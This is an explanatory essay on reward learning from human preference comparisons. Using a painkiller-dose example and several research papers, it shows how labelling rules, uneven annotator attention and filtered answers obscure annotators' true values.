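A rule about pairs is easier to detect. Suppose the rule "never favour a dose over a referral to a doctor" took 3 off A's score only in comparisons with C. Then A would usually beat B, B would usually beat C, and C would usually beat A, and the total around the cycle would be 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The exception in OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT, which sometimes let a much more helpful answer win, was somewhat similar. Whether it applied depended on both answers, so in principle its effect could be detectable.

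### Uneven attention

Rules are not the only thing that can come between values and labels. Xing is mainly interested in attention, and models a comparison as follows:

log-odds = default + attention × value difference

The value difference is the difference the annotator would see between the two answers after considering everything relevant. The default covers habits, the order of the answers and anything else that sways a choice regardless of the answers' merits. Attention is a multiplier of zero or more that can differ from pair to pair. The model draws on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people spend limited effort gathering information before they choose.

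If attention and the default are both zero, annotators split evenly no matter how much better one answer is. Xing therefore distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. For example, annotators in a hurry might not notice that answer A gives a dose unsafe for children. If they split evenly as a result, the reward model would score the two answers as about equally good.

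Making up for poor attention takes many extra labels. Xing calculates a minimum number of labels for telling which of two answers is better, given the gap in value between them. With a gap of 1, full attention and a 5% risk of error, the minimum is 4. With a tenth of that attention it is 325, because the required number grows roughly with the inverse square of attention.

If attention is low but the same for every pair, it shrinks all the score differences equally and leaves the ranking intact. Uneven attention can change the ranking even when the majority is right about every pair, as one of Xing's examples shows. The example uses the same values as the painkiller case but has no rule. At one of the scales Xing considers, annotators choose A over B and A over C 60% of the time, but B over C 88% of the time. This could happen if anyone can see that B contains more information than C, but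 checking A's dose takes work.

The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2, so the total around the cycle is 0.4 + 2 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, and no scores fit. Training a reward model produces scores anyway. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best compromise is about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B scores higher than A because it beats C more often, although A is the better answer and most annotators preferred it when they compared the two. The compromise also depends on how often each pair occurs, so a developer could change the scores by collecting more comparisons of one pair, even if annotators' views stayed the same.

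### Many explanations for the same labels

One might hope that a more flexible model could allow for rules and attention and recover the values. Xing proves that the labels alone can't support this. Pick any values for the answers and any levels of attention, and there will be some set of defaults that produces exactly the observed choices. Even if defaults are zero, differences in attention can reconcile the same choices with many different values, provided that the values point the same way as the majorities. For the labels made under the house rule, the possible explanations include these:

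| Annotator | Own values for A, B, C | Rule effect on A | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes doses but follows the rule | 2, 1, 0 | −3 | 1 for every pair |
| Likes doses very much but follows a stronger rule | 5, 1, 0 | −6 | 1 for every pair |
| Dislikes doses | −1, 1, 0 | None | 1 for every pair |
| Detests doses but hardly looks at answers that contain them | −10, 1, 0 | None | 0.18 for A–B, 0.10 for A–C, 1 for B–C |

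All four annotators choose A over B 12% of the time, A over C 27% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. A developer could add a prior assumption, for example that most people want to know the dose. The fitted values would then favour one of the first two rows, but because of the assumption and not the labels.

Ambiguity of this kind is common in reward learning, and some of it is harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) analyses it for systems that make sequences of decisions. The paper groups together all reward functions that would generate identical data. Even unlimited data can only reveal which group contains the true reward function. If every function in that group leads to the same outcome for the developer's purpose, the developer can use any of them.

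Adding 10 to all three painkiller scores is harmless by this standard, because the trained chatbot stays the same. The ambiguity between values and rules is harmless only for some purposes. Once any rule has taken effect, all four annotators in the table favour B, then C, then A, so a company that wants a chatbot that follows the rule doesn't need to know which annotator it hired. It does need to know if it wants to plan for the rule being dropped, because two of the annotators would then put A first and two would put it last.

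Skalse and colleagues also prove that if data is too ambiguous for a purpose, so is anything computed from it. A larger reward model or a different training algorithm, such as DPO, therefore can't help if it uses the same labels. Data from a different source can help if it is ambiguous in a different way.

### Cycles and response times in real data

Xing tested the cycle condition on 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes comparing 64 models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. This left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The scores were for whole models, not single answers.

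The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained. Chance alone produces some misfit, so Xing used those scores to simulate the votes 2,000 times. The misfit averaged 2.5% across the simulations and reached 4.2% in only 0.8% of them. This is fairly good evidence that a single score per model doesn't fully explain the votes, but the effect is small, and no individual cycle stood out. The result also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side, and is no longer statistically significant if pairs with few votes are included as well.

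Arena's voters are users of a public website, not contractors with a rulebook, so a labelling rule is unlikely to have caused the cycles. Uneven attention may have caused them, but Xing notes that pooling votes from different people and different prompts could also do so. The test is therefore limited as a way to find hidden rules, because ordinary comparisons can fail it without any rule, and labels made under a rule can pass it perfectly, as the painkiller case shows.

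A second dataset provided more direct evidence about attention. In an experiment by Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true difference, which is never known for values. A one-step increase in the difference raised the log-odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive participant and 2.70 for the most sensitive. So the same true difference can look six times larger in one person's choices than in another's.

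Response times carried more information than choices about how much better one bar was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was greatest. Xing calculated that a single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better, but only 0.0001 bits about how much better. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, which is little for any one choice but comes from outside the labels. An extra second spent looking at one bar was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, almost as much as one step in quality. However, people may look longer at what they have already begun to choose, so gaze may be partly a result of the choice. Judging angles is also far simpler than judging medical advice, so the figures may not carry over to the labelling of text.

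### Absolute rules and rules that people sometimes ignore

The house rule in the example is mild, since A still wins some of the time, but many real rules allow no exceptions. If annotators never choose A, its log-odds against B and C are minus infinity. Xing's cycle condition then doesn't apply, because it requires every answer to have some chance of winning.

Each comparison that A loses lowers its score in proportion to the probability that the network still assigns to A winning. That probability is 12% when A is 2 below B, and 0.7% when it is 5 below. The reductions shrink but never reach zero, so A's score would keep falling as long as training continued. Its final value depends on when the developer stops and on any penalty for large scores. It no longer depends on how much the annotators value A, because under the rule an annotator who values A at 2 and one who values it at −10 would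 produce identical labels.

With few labels, it can be hard even to tell whether a rule is absolute. Under the milder house rule, A would lose its first ten comparisons with B about 28% of the time.

Now suppose that the rule is absolute but annotators apply it to only 80% of comparisons, at random, and otherwise follow their own values. A can win only in the remaining 20%. It beats B 0.2 × 0.73 ≈ 15% of the time and C 0.2 × 0.88 ≈ 18% of the time, while B still beats C 73% of the time. The log-odds are about −1.76, −1.54 and 1, so the total around the cycle is −1.76 + 1 + 1.54 = 0.78. Careless compliance has left a trace that perfect obedience to the milder rule did not. (The pooled figures would be the same if 80% of annotators always obeyed and the rest never did.)

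The trace is easy to miss because the best-fitting scores give predictions that are off by only three or four percentage points. Those scores are about −1.30 for A, 0.81 for B and 0 for C, and they predict that A will win 11% of comparisons with B and 21% of those with C. A developer would need about 130 labels on each of the three pairs for the total around the cycle to reach twice its standard error. Reward modelling datasets seldom repeat a comparison, so the developer would have to commission these labels.

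If the developer knew how annotators were applying the rule, they could recover the annotators' values from the trace. The developer has three observed percentages and three unknowns: how often annotators obey, how far A is above B, and how far B is above C. The comparisons of B with C show a gap of 1. A beats C about 1.2 times as often as it beats B, which under Bradley-Terry can only happen if A is another 1 above B. If A were instead 2 above B and annotators obeyed 83% of the time, A would beat B just as often but would beat C 15.8% of the time instead of 17.6%. Distinguishing these two cases would take thousands of labels. The developer would also have to rule out other causes, because an annotator who dislikes doses and pays uneven attention could produce the same three percentages.

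### Lifting the rule for some of the labels

The simplest remedy is to have annotators label the same pairs with and without the rule. The difference between the two sets of log-odds is the effect of the rule. In the original example this is 3 for A against B, 3 for A against C, and 0 for B against C. If the two figures for A match, the rule takes a fixed amount off A. The figure for B against C should be zero because the rule concerns neither, so any other result would suggest that annotators had become more or less careful. With the rule that annotators ignore a fifth of the time, the figures for A would be 2.76 and 3.54, so the effect of that rule isn't a fixed penalty.

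Collecting labels both with and without the rule makes sense when an organiser has a large dataset made under the rule and can afford only a small sample without it. The small sample directly reveals values only for its own pairs, but the organiser can also use it to correct the large dataset. If the rule lowers by 3 the score of every answer that states a dose, the organiser can estimate that reduction from the small sample and add it back to the scores of all such answers in the large dataset.

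A reward model is less able to separate people's values from a rule the stronger the rule is. Xing shows that when the default and the level of attention are known, a label is most informative about values if the choice could easily go either way. Strong rules make choices predictable, so each label is less informative. To measure A's lead over B as precisely as without a rule, an organiser would need nearly twice as many labels if the penalty was 3, and about 30 times as many if it was 6. Under an absolute rule, no number of labels would be enough, and only labels made without the rule would help.

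Annotators also have to be able to set the rule aside. Someone who has spent months rejecting answers that give doses may keep doing so out of habit, or because they suspect the company is testing them. If 1 point of the penalty persisted in the labels meant to be free of the rule, the organiser would wrongly conclude that the annotator valued A and B equally and that the rule took off 2 points. The same people should do both kinds of labelling, or the organiser should assign people to each kind at random. Otherwise, the labels might differ because the annotators do. Röttger and colleagues' hate speech experiment had a similar design, but it measured how far annotators agreed, not what they valued.

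### Comparing two prohibited answers

An organiser that can't lift the rule can ask annotators to compare two answers that both break it. For example, an annotator might compare A, which they value at 2, with a version of A without the cautions, which they value at 0.5. The rule lowers both values by 3, so the gap remains 1.5 and A wins 82% of the time with or without the rule. Even an absolute rule might leave annotators free to follow their own preferences here, since it doesn't specify which of two prohibited answers to choose.

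This works only if both answers incur the same penalty. If annotators think giving a dose without cautions is a worse breach and take 4 off instead of 3, the gap grows to 2.5 and A wins 92% of the time. The organiser would then overestimate how much annotators care about cautions. Answers that differ only in tone or layout are more likely to incur equal penalties than answers that differ in risk, but the organiser often wants to learn about differences in risk.

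Even with equal penalties, these comparisons only rank prohibited answers against one another, and comparing B with C only ranks permitted ones. Neither shows how far above or below the permitted answers the annotator would put the prohibited ones without the rule. The organiser needs that number to tell whether people want doses at all.

### Using the strength of a preference

If response times reveal how large a difference is, they might also help to separate values from rules. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) trains reward models on such signals. Because some people work faster than others, it sorts the comparisons into groups, for example one for each annotator, and ranks them by speed within each group. If an annotator took 1.2 seconds on one pair and 2.3 seconds on another, the method trains the reward model to put a larger gap between the answers in the quicker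 pair. It also trains the model to score each chosen answer above the rejected one. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary logistic loss, so developers can also include labels without response times.

ResponseRank assumes only that, within a group, a stronger signal goes with a stronger preference, so it doesn't need a particular formula linking speed to preference strength. In simulations where that assumption roughly held, it matched a standard reward model while using 61–83% of the data.

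Real labels gave mixed results. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers to 5,323 prompts, with four annotations for each comparison. Response times did not help, possibly because the workers also had to give reasons and fill in other ratings, which added to the time. Asking workers whether their preference was slight or clear improved accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 0.6 percentage points, which could have been chance. The best signal was how many of the four annotators agreed, which improved accuracy by 3 points. With it, the model needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the standard one.

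None of these experiments involved a rule, and under a rule the signals may measure the wrong thing. The clearest case is agreement, the signal that worked best on MultiPref. Under the house rule, all four annotators would choose B over A about 60% of the time, but B over C only 29% of the time. ResponseRank would treat the greater agreement as a stronger preference and push A further below B, reinforcing the effect of the rule.

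Response times are less predictable. Spotting a dose takes no thought, so annotators might reject A immediately, and ResponseRank would treat this as a strong preference for B. Or they might hesitate because they wanted to choose A and weren't allowed to. In that case, slow but nearly unanimous choices of B could indicate a conflict between values and the rule. ResponseRank wouldn't detect this because it treats slow choices as weak preferences, but a method designed for the purpose might. To find out what hesitation means, a developer would have to time the same annotators with the rule lifted, and their new labels would already show which answer they preferred.

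## What is lost when prohibited answers are never compared?

Suppose the painkiller company enforces its ban on doses by filtering out answer A instead of instructing annotators. The annotators then compare only B with C, and every label is sincere because they follow no rule. We can correctly infer from the labels that B's score is 1 above C's, but we learn nothing about A.

The reward model will still score A, based on what it has learned from other answers. If it has learned that annotators like information, it might score A at 2, since A contains more than B. If it has learned that they like general explanations, it might score A at 0 or −1. All of these scores fit the comparisons of B with C equally well.

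The choice matters because the filter covers only the training comparisons, so the language model can still write A. With the same starting model as before and β at 1, A would make up 67% of the chatbot's answers if the reward model scored it at 2, 21% at 0 and 9% at −1. In each case, the share would not depend on anyone's opinion of doses.

### What a set of comparisons contains

Pukdee and colleagues start from the dataset and ask what preferences it encodes, without assuming that scores exist. For each prompt and pair of answers, they define:

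preference for B over C = (times B beat C) / (times B beat C + times C beat B)

If answer B won 73 of 100 comparisons with another answer, its win rate is 0.73. The filter removes every comparison between A and B, so A's win rate against B is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. An undefined win rate differs from an even split, which would be evidence that annotators find the two answers about equally good.

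The Bradley-Terry model can represent these preferences if each answer can be assigned a positive number, its strength, so that in every compared pair the odds of one answer beating the other equal the ratio of their strengths. This is equivalent to Xing's cycle condition. Pukdee and colleagues also describe one way to produce data that meet it, which is to draw the winner for each prompt from one distribution of answers and the loser, independently, from another. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability among winners to its probability among losers. Editing a losing answer to make the winner, as some of Anthropic's workers did, breaks this independence, so the model may not fit such data.

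The same ratio shows how a filter differs from an absolute rule. Under an absolute rule, A appears among the losers but never among the winners, so the ratio is zero and the score tends towards minus infinity, which is misleading evidence against A. Under a filter, A appears in neither group, so the ratio is undefined and the comparisons provide no evidence about A.

### Rare pairs count for little

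Pukdee and colleagues prove that, even when no scores fit perfectly, minimising the logistic loss gives the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the observed ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often each pair occurs, so pairs that annotators never compare have no weight.

A filter that removes some comparisons can change the ranking of the answers that stay in the data. In Xing's example of uneven attention, annotators choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. Suppose a filter against near-duplicates removes the comparisons of A with B, because both contain information. The fitted scores are then 0.41 for A, 1.99 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks well ahead. If the filter instead removes the comparisons of B with C, the same annotators' choices give A a score of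 0.41 and B and C scores of 0, so A ranks first.

More labels don't solve this. Pukdee and colleagues simulated preferences that no scores could reproduce, but whose closest fit they knew in advance. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores' typical error relative to that fit fell from 0.25 to 0.07. But the predicted choice probabilities were still wrong by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 points when the Bradley-Terry model was correct.

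### A filter that splits the comparisons in two

Imagine the company relaxes its filter a little. Annotators may now compare two answers that state a dose, but never one that states a dose with one that doesn't. Let D be a version of A without the cautions, which the annotator values at 0.5. Drawing a line between each pair that annotators compare gives this graph:

```
   State a dose            State no dose

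   A --------- D           B --------- C
```

These comparisons rank the answers within each half but not across the divide, so all these scores fit equally well:

| Scores for A, D, B, C | A beats D | B beats C | Prediction for A against B, which nobody compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0.5, 1, 0 | 82% | 73% | 73% |
| 7, 5.5, 1, 0 | 82% | 73% | 99.8% |
| −1, −2.5, 1, 0 | 82% | 73% | 12% |

If answers that state a dose are never compared with the other answers to a prompt, each group's scores have their own unknown zero point. This affects the chatbot, whereas a single unknown zero point shared by all the answers would not, because nobody can tell whether the answers that state a dose belong above or below the others.

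Comparing any answer on the left with any on the right would connect the two halves. A hundred comparisons of A with B would measure A's lead with a standard error of about 0.23, and the other gaps between the halves could then be calculated by addition. Collecting the missing labels would therefore take little work if the company allowed it.

### How margin and connectivity govern the data needed

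Most filters are less thorough, and some prohibited answers get through or resemble permitted ones closely enough for the network to learn something about them. Pukdee and colleagues measure how much can be learned from such data with a quantity they call connectivity. It is based on two squared differences between a pair of reward models of the kind a developer might train. The first is between their score gaps in the training comparisons. The second is between their scores on the answers that matter in use, ignoring any difference that is constant across a prompt's answers. Connectivity is the lowest ratio of the first to the second that any two such models can produce.

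Under the original filter, two models could agree about B and C but give A very different scores. They would then disagree only outside the training data, so connectivity would be zero. In the graph with four answers it is also zero. If a third of the comparisons were of A with B, and the rest were divided equally between the two halves, connectivity would be 0.78. If only one comparison in a hundred crossed the divide, it would be 0.04. (For a fixed list of answers that matter equally, connectivity is the number of answers multiplied by the graph's Fiedler value, a standard measure of how well its parts hang together.)

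The other quantity is the margin, the true gap between two answers' scores. A reward model orders a pair correctly whenever its error in the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so it can make larger errors on pairs with large margins and still order them correctly.

Pukdee and colleagues prove two bounds that hold with high probability. The first limits the average squared error in the score gaps to a term divided by connectivity. That term shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so if connectivity is halved, a developer needs about four times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. If connectivity is zero, the bound provides no guarantee.

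The second bound is on the share of pairs that the model orders correctly. For any margin, this share is at least the proportion of pairs whose true scores differ by at least that margin, minus a penalty. The penalty grows as connectivity falls, and it quadruples when the margin is halved. Both bounds assume that true scores exist and that the network can represent them.

Simulations with 16 invented items and known scores mostly supported this. Spreading the scores evenly without changing their order made them easier to learn, especially from few comparisons. Choosing extremely easy or extremely hard losing answers cut connectivity from about 4 to below 0.04 and lowered accuracy. But high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and increasing it helped only when the margins were large enough.

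Pukdee and colleagues also trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real dataset. They tested the models on general requests from UltraFeedback, with another reward model supplying the correct answers.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity to the test (× 10,000) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
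| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets with many safety questions had the lowest connectivity to the general test and the lowest accuracy. But four datasets are too few to establish much, and PKU-SafeRLHF did slightly better than Anthropic's data despite having about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because the test used the same kind of request it contains. Still, the experiment suggests that a reward model can learn little about questions outside a dataset's scope, even when the dataset is large and full of clear preferences.

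Developers can check connectivity before paying for labels, because it depends on which answers are compared, not on which ones annotators prefer. For a reward model that adds up weighted features, such as length or the presence of a dose, connectivity is zero if a feature that matters in use never differs between the two answers in a training pair. The graph with four answers has zero connectivity even though half its comparisons contain doses, because both answers in those pairs state one. Measuring a preference for doses requires annotators to compare an answer that states a dose with one that doesn't.

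### Assuming that people had options they never saw

Developers can make a filter's effects worse by forgetting that it was applied. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

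The painkiller version shows how quickly this error can build up. Suppose a learner is undecided between two annotators, one who values A, B and C at 2, 1 and 0, and one who values them at −1, 1 and 0. When only B and C are on offer, both choose B 73% of the time, so the learner can't distinguish them from the labels. If the learner wrongly assumes that A was also available, it expects the first annotator to choose B 24% of the time and C 9%, and the second to choose B 67% of the time and C 24%. Either choice therefore raises the learner's odds that the annotator dislikes doses by a factor of about 2.7. After ten labels, all from comparisons in which neither answer gave a dose, the learner would put these odds at roughly 22,000 to 1.

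Developers who train ordinary reward models avoid mistaking the absence of prohibited answers for evidence of annotators' preferences, because the logistic loss uses only the two answers the annotator saw. The risk is greater when developers learn from answers that people write themselves. If a company forbids its contractors to state doses, developers who assume the contractors could have written anything will interpret the absence of doses as a preference.

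Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulations of a robot learning from demonstrated routes across a grid with patches of lava. A simulated person chose the best route from one set of options, and the robot interpreted that choice as if it came from another set. They simulated each class of error with 24 combinations of sets and grids. They measured regret, the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the person's real options.

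| Class | Where the best option was | Options the robot assumed | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In both sets | Only some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | In both sets | All the person's options and some extra | −0.04 |
| A3 | In both sets | Some of the person's options and some extra | −0.001 |
| B2 | Only in the robot's set | All the person's options and some extra | 0.23 |
| B3 | Only in the robot's set | Some of the person's options and some extra | 2.06 |

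There is no class B1, because if the robot assumes only some of the person's real options, it can't assume one that the person lacked. The median regret was zero in every class, so most errors did no damage. A1 and A2 cancel out because the person makes the same choice from either set, so swapping the sets turns any harm into an equal benefit.

B3 was by far the most harmful class, with a worst-case regret of 24.7. It is the only class in which the person's choice can be the worst of all the options the robot assumes were available, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose an annotator can choose only between C and an answer about gardening, and picks C. A learner that assumes the options were A, B and C will infer that this person prefers the least informative answer.

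Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options when in doubt, since this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. That is poor advice for a supply filter. If the annotator likes doses, adding the missing A to the assumed options is a B2 error, because the filter removed the answer they would have liked best. The error is harmless only if the annotator dislikes doses, and the company was trying to find out whether they do. It is safer to record which options each person could choose. The simulations used artificial choices and mostly random sets of options, so the sizes of the regrets shouldn't be applied to language models.

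### Generating answers that differ

Answers can be missing even if nobody filters them out, because language models tend to write similar things. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for Meta. They were given everyday requests and chose between answers that reflected different values. The values lay on two scales, one from traditional values, such as religion and family, to secular and rational ones, and the other from economic and physical security, or "survival" values, to self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within each country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, their answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, matching only 41% of people's preference scores.

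Dataset builders usually draw each candidate answer independently. On average, only 15% of sets of four drawn this way included an answer expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. Making the model's wording more random didn't reliably raise these figures. They rose to 60% and 53% when Zhang and colleagues instead asked one model to write four answers together that represented "diverse values", without naming any. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

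To see whether the change made preferences easier to learn, they used GPT-4o as an annotator with known values. It always chose the answer that best expressed a given value. They then trained models on its choices and had it judge how often their new answers expressed that value better than the original model's. A rate of 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for a model with 8 billion parameters, trained with DPO after fine-tuning on the chosen answers:

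| Value to be learned | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, answers written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model asked for varied answers did better than 21 models that weren't. Across all the values, training methods and model sizes, answers written together gave the best result in 31 of 32 cases. The exception was teaching survival values to the smaller model with examples in its prompt. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and marked the results, and it agreed with hand labels only 78–86% of the time, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

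Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each conversation's first turn, annotators chose among three answers written together and one ordinary answer. In later turns, the model wrote all four together. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions on the same answers vary. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, and 44% of comparisons include a written explanation. The instructions asked for personal opinions and told annotators, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value."

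Despite this freedom, the dataset also limited which questions annotators were given. A language model wrote the ready-made prompts and was told to avoid physical health, mental health, politics and several other subjects, so the painkiller question shouldn't be among them. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but then no planned group of people would compare the same answers. Annotators also had to know some English, and in most countries they were better educated than a representative sample would be.

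A request for diverse values is also too vague to guarantee variety on a particular point. To study doses, a company would have to ask for answers with and without them, and show those answers to annotators often enough. The answers should preferably be alike in length and tone, so that annotators don't choose between them for those reasons. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, give a small example in which only one question out of many reveals anything about one feature. Annotators who receive questions at random will rarely see that question. The paper's method calculates in advance how often to ask each question, so that no set of answers is left with a badly estimated ranking. With three features, the method needs at most six different questions, however many the company has. But it can choose only from the available questions,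 which must together cover every feature.

### When nobody may see the prohibited answer

If the company won't show A to anyone, it can still look for indirect evidence. Annotators could compare permitted answers that come progressively closer to stating a dose, from a general description to a note that the packet gives the maximum. If they preferred the more specific answer each time, they might also prefer A, or they might want detail only up to the point where a mistake could hurt someone. Their labels for the permitted answers would be the same either way.

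Comparisons on another subject have a similar weakness. People may well want an exact fertiliser dose for a tomato plant, but that shows what they want when they ask a chatbot about painkillers only if they regard the risks as similar. The company might instead let a few pharmacists, who don't need to ask a chatbot for the dose, compare A with B under supervision. This would add the missing link to the graph, but it would measure the pharmacists' values.

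Finally, the company could describe A without showing it and ask people whether they would want an answer that states a dose. Their replies would be useful, but they would be opinions about a kind of answer rather than A itself. Someone who likes the idea might still reject A after reading it, for example because the cautions are hard to follow.

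## What do annotators do when they are given a rule?

The painkiller calculations mostly assume that annotators recognise every answer that states a dose and take the same 3 points off it. Real annotators have to decide whether a rule covers an answer, and how they decide depends partly on what the organiser asks. Some annotators may also have no settled view for the rule to override.

### Judging facts and judging violations

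In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people apply a rule as its wording implies. They invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about which dogs may live in an apartment building, and guidelines for forum comments. Each of these four codes prohibited three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 photographs or comments and recruited people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

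Twenty people saw the rule, said whether an item broke it, and ticked which of three features justified their verdict. Another 20 never saw the rule and said which of the features were present. The researchers then counted the item as a violation if any feature was present. Since the rules depended only on those features, the two methods should have given the same results.

People who saw the rule found fewer violations than people who did not. The gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. Among meals whose features people disagreed about, the verdicts differed significantly for 63%.

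The rule also affected what people reported seeing. For 11 of the 12 features, people judging violations were less likely to say the feature was present. Someone who excuses a borderline dog also tends not to tick the box for "large".

Balagopalan and colleagues ruled out several explanations. They told a third group why it was judging the items, for example to assess whether meals were "healthy and wholesome", but didn't show it the rule, and a gap remained. Asking whether an item complied, instead of whether it broke the rule, made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict. The researchers suggest that people gave the benefit of the doubt because a wrong accusation can hurt someone, whereas a wrong description is only inaccurate. They didn't test this, and the size of the effect may differ for trained contractors applying a real policy.

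The difference carried over to models. Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels, then tested them against verdicts from people who had seen the rule. Classifiers trained on the factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Their accuracy fell about as much as it did when the researchers corrupted 20–40% of the training labels or discarded 50–95% of the data. For forum comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1%, while training the smaller model on verdicts instead improved it by 5.5%. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, however.

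Balagopalan and colleagues treat whether a post is hateful as a factual question, and asking whether it breaks the rules is a further step. Röttger and colleagues asked even their prescriptive group only whether a post was hateful, so this distinction differs from the one between descriptive and prescriptive labelling.

### From single verdicts to comparisons

All these people judged one item at a time. A yes-or-no verdict needs a threshold, and people who saw the rule seem to have set theirs higher. If annotators instead say which of two answers breaks a rule more badly, a higher threshold shouldn't matter, because it applies equally to both answers.

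The threshold also matters in ordinary preference labelling, because annotators have to decide whether the rule covers an answer before they mark it down. Suppose a new answer, E, tells the user to take one or two tablets but doesn't give their strength. An annotator values E at 1.5 and C, the referral to a doctor, at 0. If people were asked the factual question of whether E states a dose, 70% would say yes, but only 50% would say that it breaks the rule, a gap of the size found for meals and dogs.

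If annotators subtract 3 from E's value whenever they think the rule applies, E beats C half the time. A developer who relied on the factual labels would expect E to win only 37% of the time. To explain the extra wins, the developer would have to raise E's value from 1.5 to about 2.3, mistaking the annotators' leniency about the rule for a preference for the answer.

The same problem affects a company that splits up the task and asks annotators separately whether each answer states a dose. The company gets better information about the answers, but if it automatically applies the ban to every answer marked "yes", the ban will probably be stricter than the one its annotators would have enforced. The company has to ask annotators about the rule itself to learn how they apply it.

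### When principles conflict

Annotators usually work with several principles at once, and these can point in different directions. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measure how much this leaves for annotators to decide. They borrow the word "discretion" from legal theory, where it refers to a judge's latitude when the law doesn't settle a case. For each pair of answers, they ask whether each principle favours one answer, the other, or neither. There are three possible results:

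| Result | Definition | In the painkiller case |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other | A against a copy without the cautions: "avoid harm" favours A, and nothing favours the copy |
| Conflict | At least two principles favour different answers | A against C: "be helpful" favours A, and "refer to experts" favours C |
| Indifference | No principle favours either answer | Two referrals to a doctor in slightly different words |

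Buyl and colleagues define "arbitrariness" as the share of consensus pairs in which an annotator chose the answer the principles did not favor. When principles conflict, they record which one the annotator sided with. They then give each principle a priority weight, using the same logistic formula as Bradley-Terry but comparing principles instead of answers. If annotators side with "refer to experts" over "be helpful" in 73% of conflicts between the two, the weight of "refer to experts" is 1 higher.

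They applied these measures to PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Neither dataset came with a full list of principles, so they borrowed 21 from an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, and had GPT-4o judge which answer each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. In HH-RLHF, annotators gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, and little to helpfulness, obedience and free speech. No principle prevailed in every conflict. Where the principles agreed, annotators chose against them in 28.9% of cases in HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF.

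The weights show how conflicts are settled in the labels, which may not be how the annotators themselves would settle them. With no rule, the painkiller annotator's log-odds for A over C are 2, so if these two answers were the only evidence, "be helpful" would weigh 2 more than "refer to experts". Under the house rule, the log-odds are −1, so "refer to experts" would weigh 1 more. The penalty shifts the difference by 3, although the annotator's values stay the same. Helpfulness probably ranks low in HH-RLHF for a similar reason, since Anthropic asked the workers who produced this half of the data to judge harm.

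### Is it really arbitrary?

"Arbitrariness" is a harsh word for what Buyl and colleagues measured, because the annotators had never been given the 21 principles. If two answers are equally harmless but one is more useful, "Be helpful" alone produces a consensus, yet a worker whose job is to judge harm can choose either answer without breaking any instruction. Razeghi describes choices against a consensus as misreading or ignoring the principles, but annotators who never saw the principles could not have misread them.

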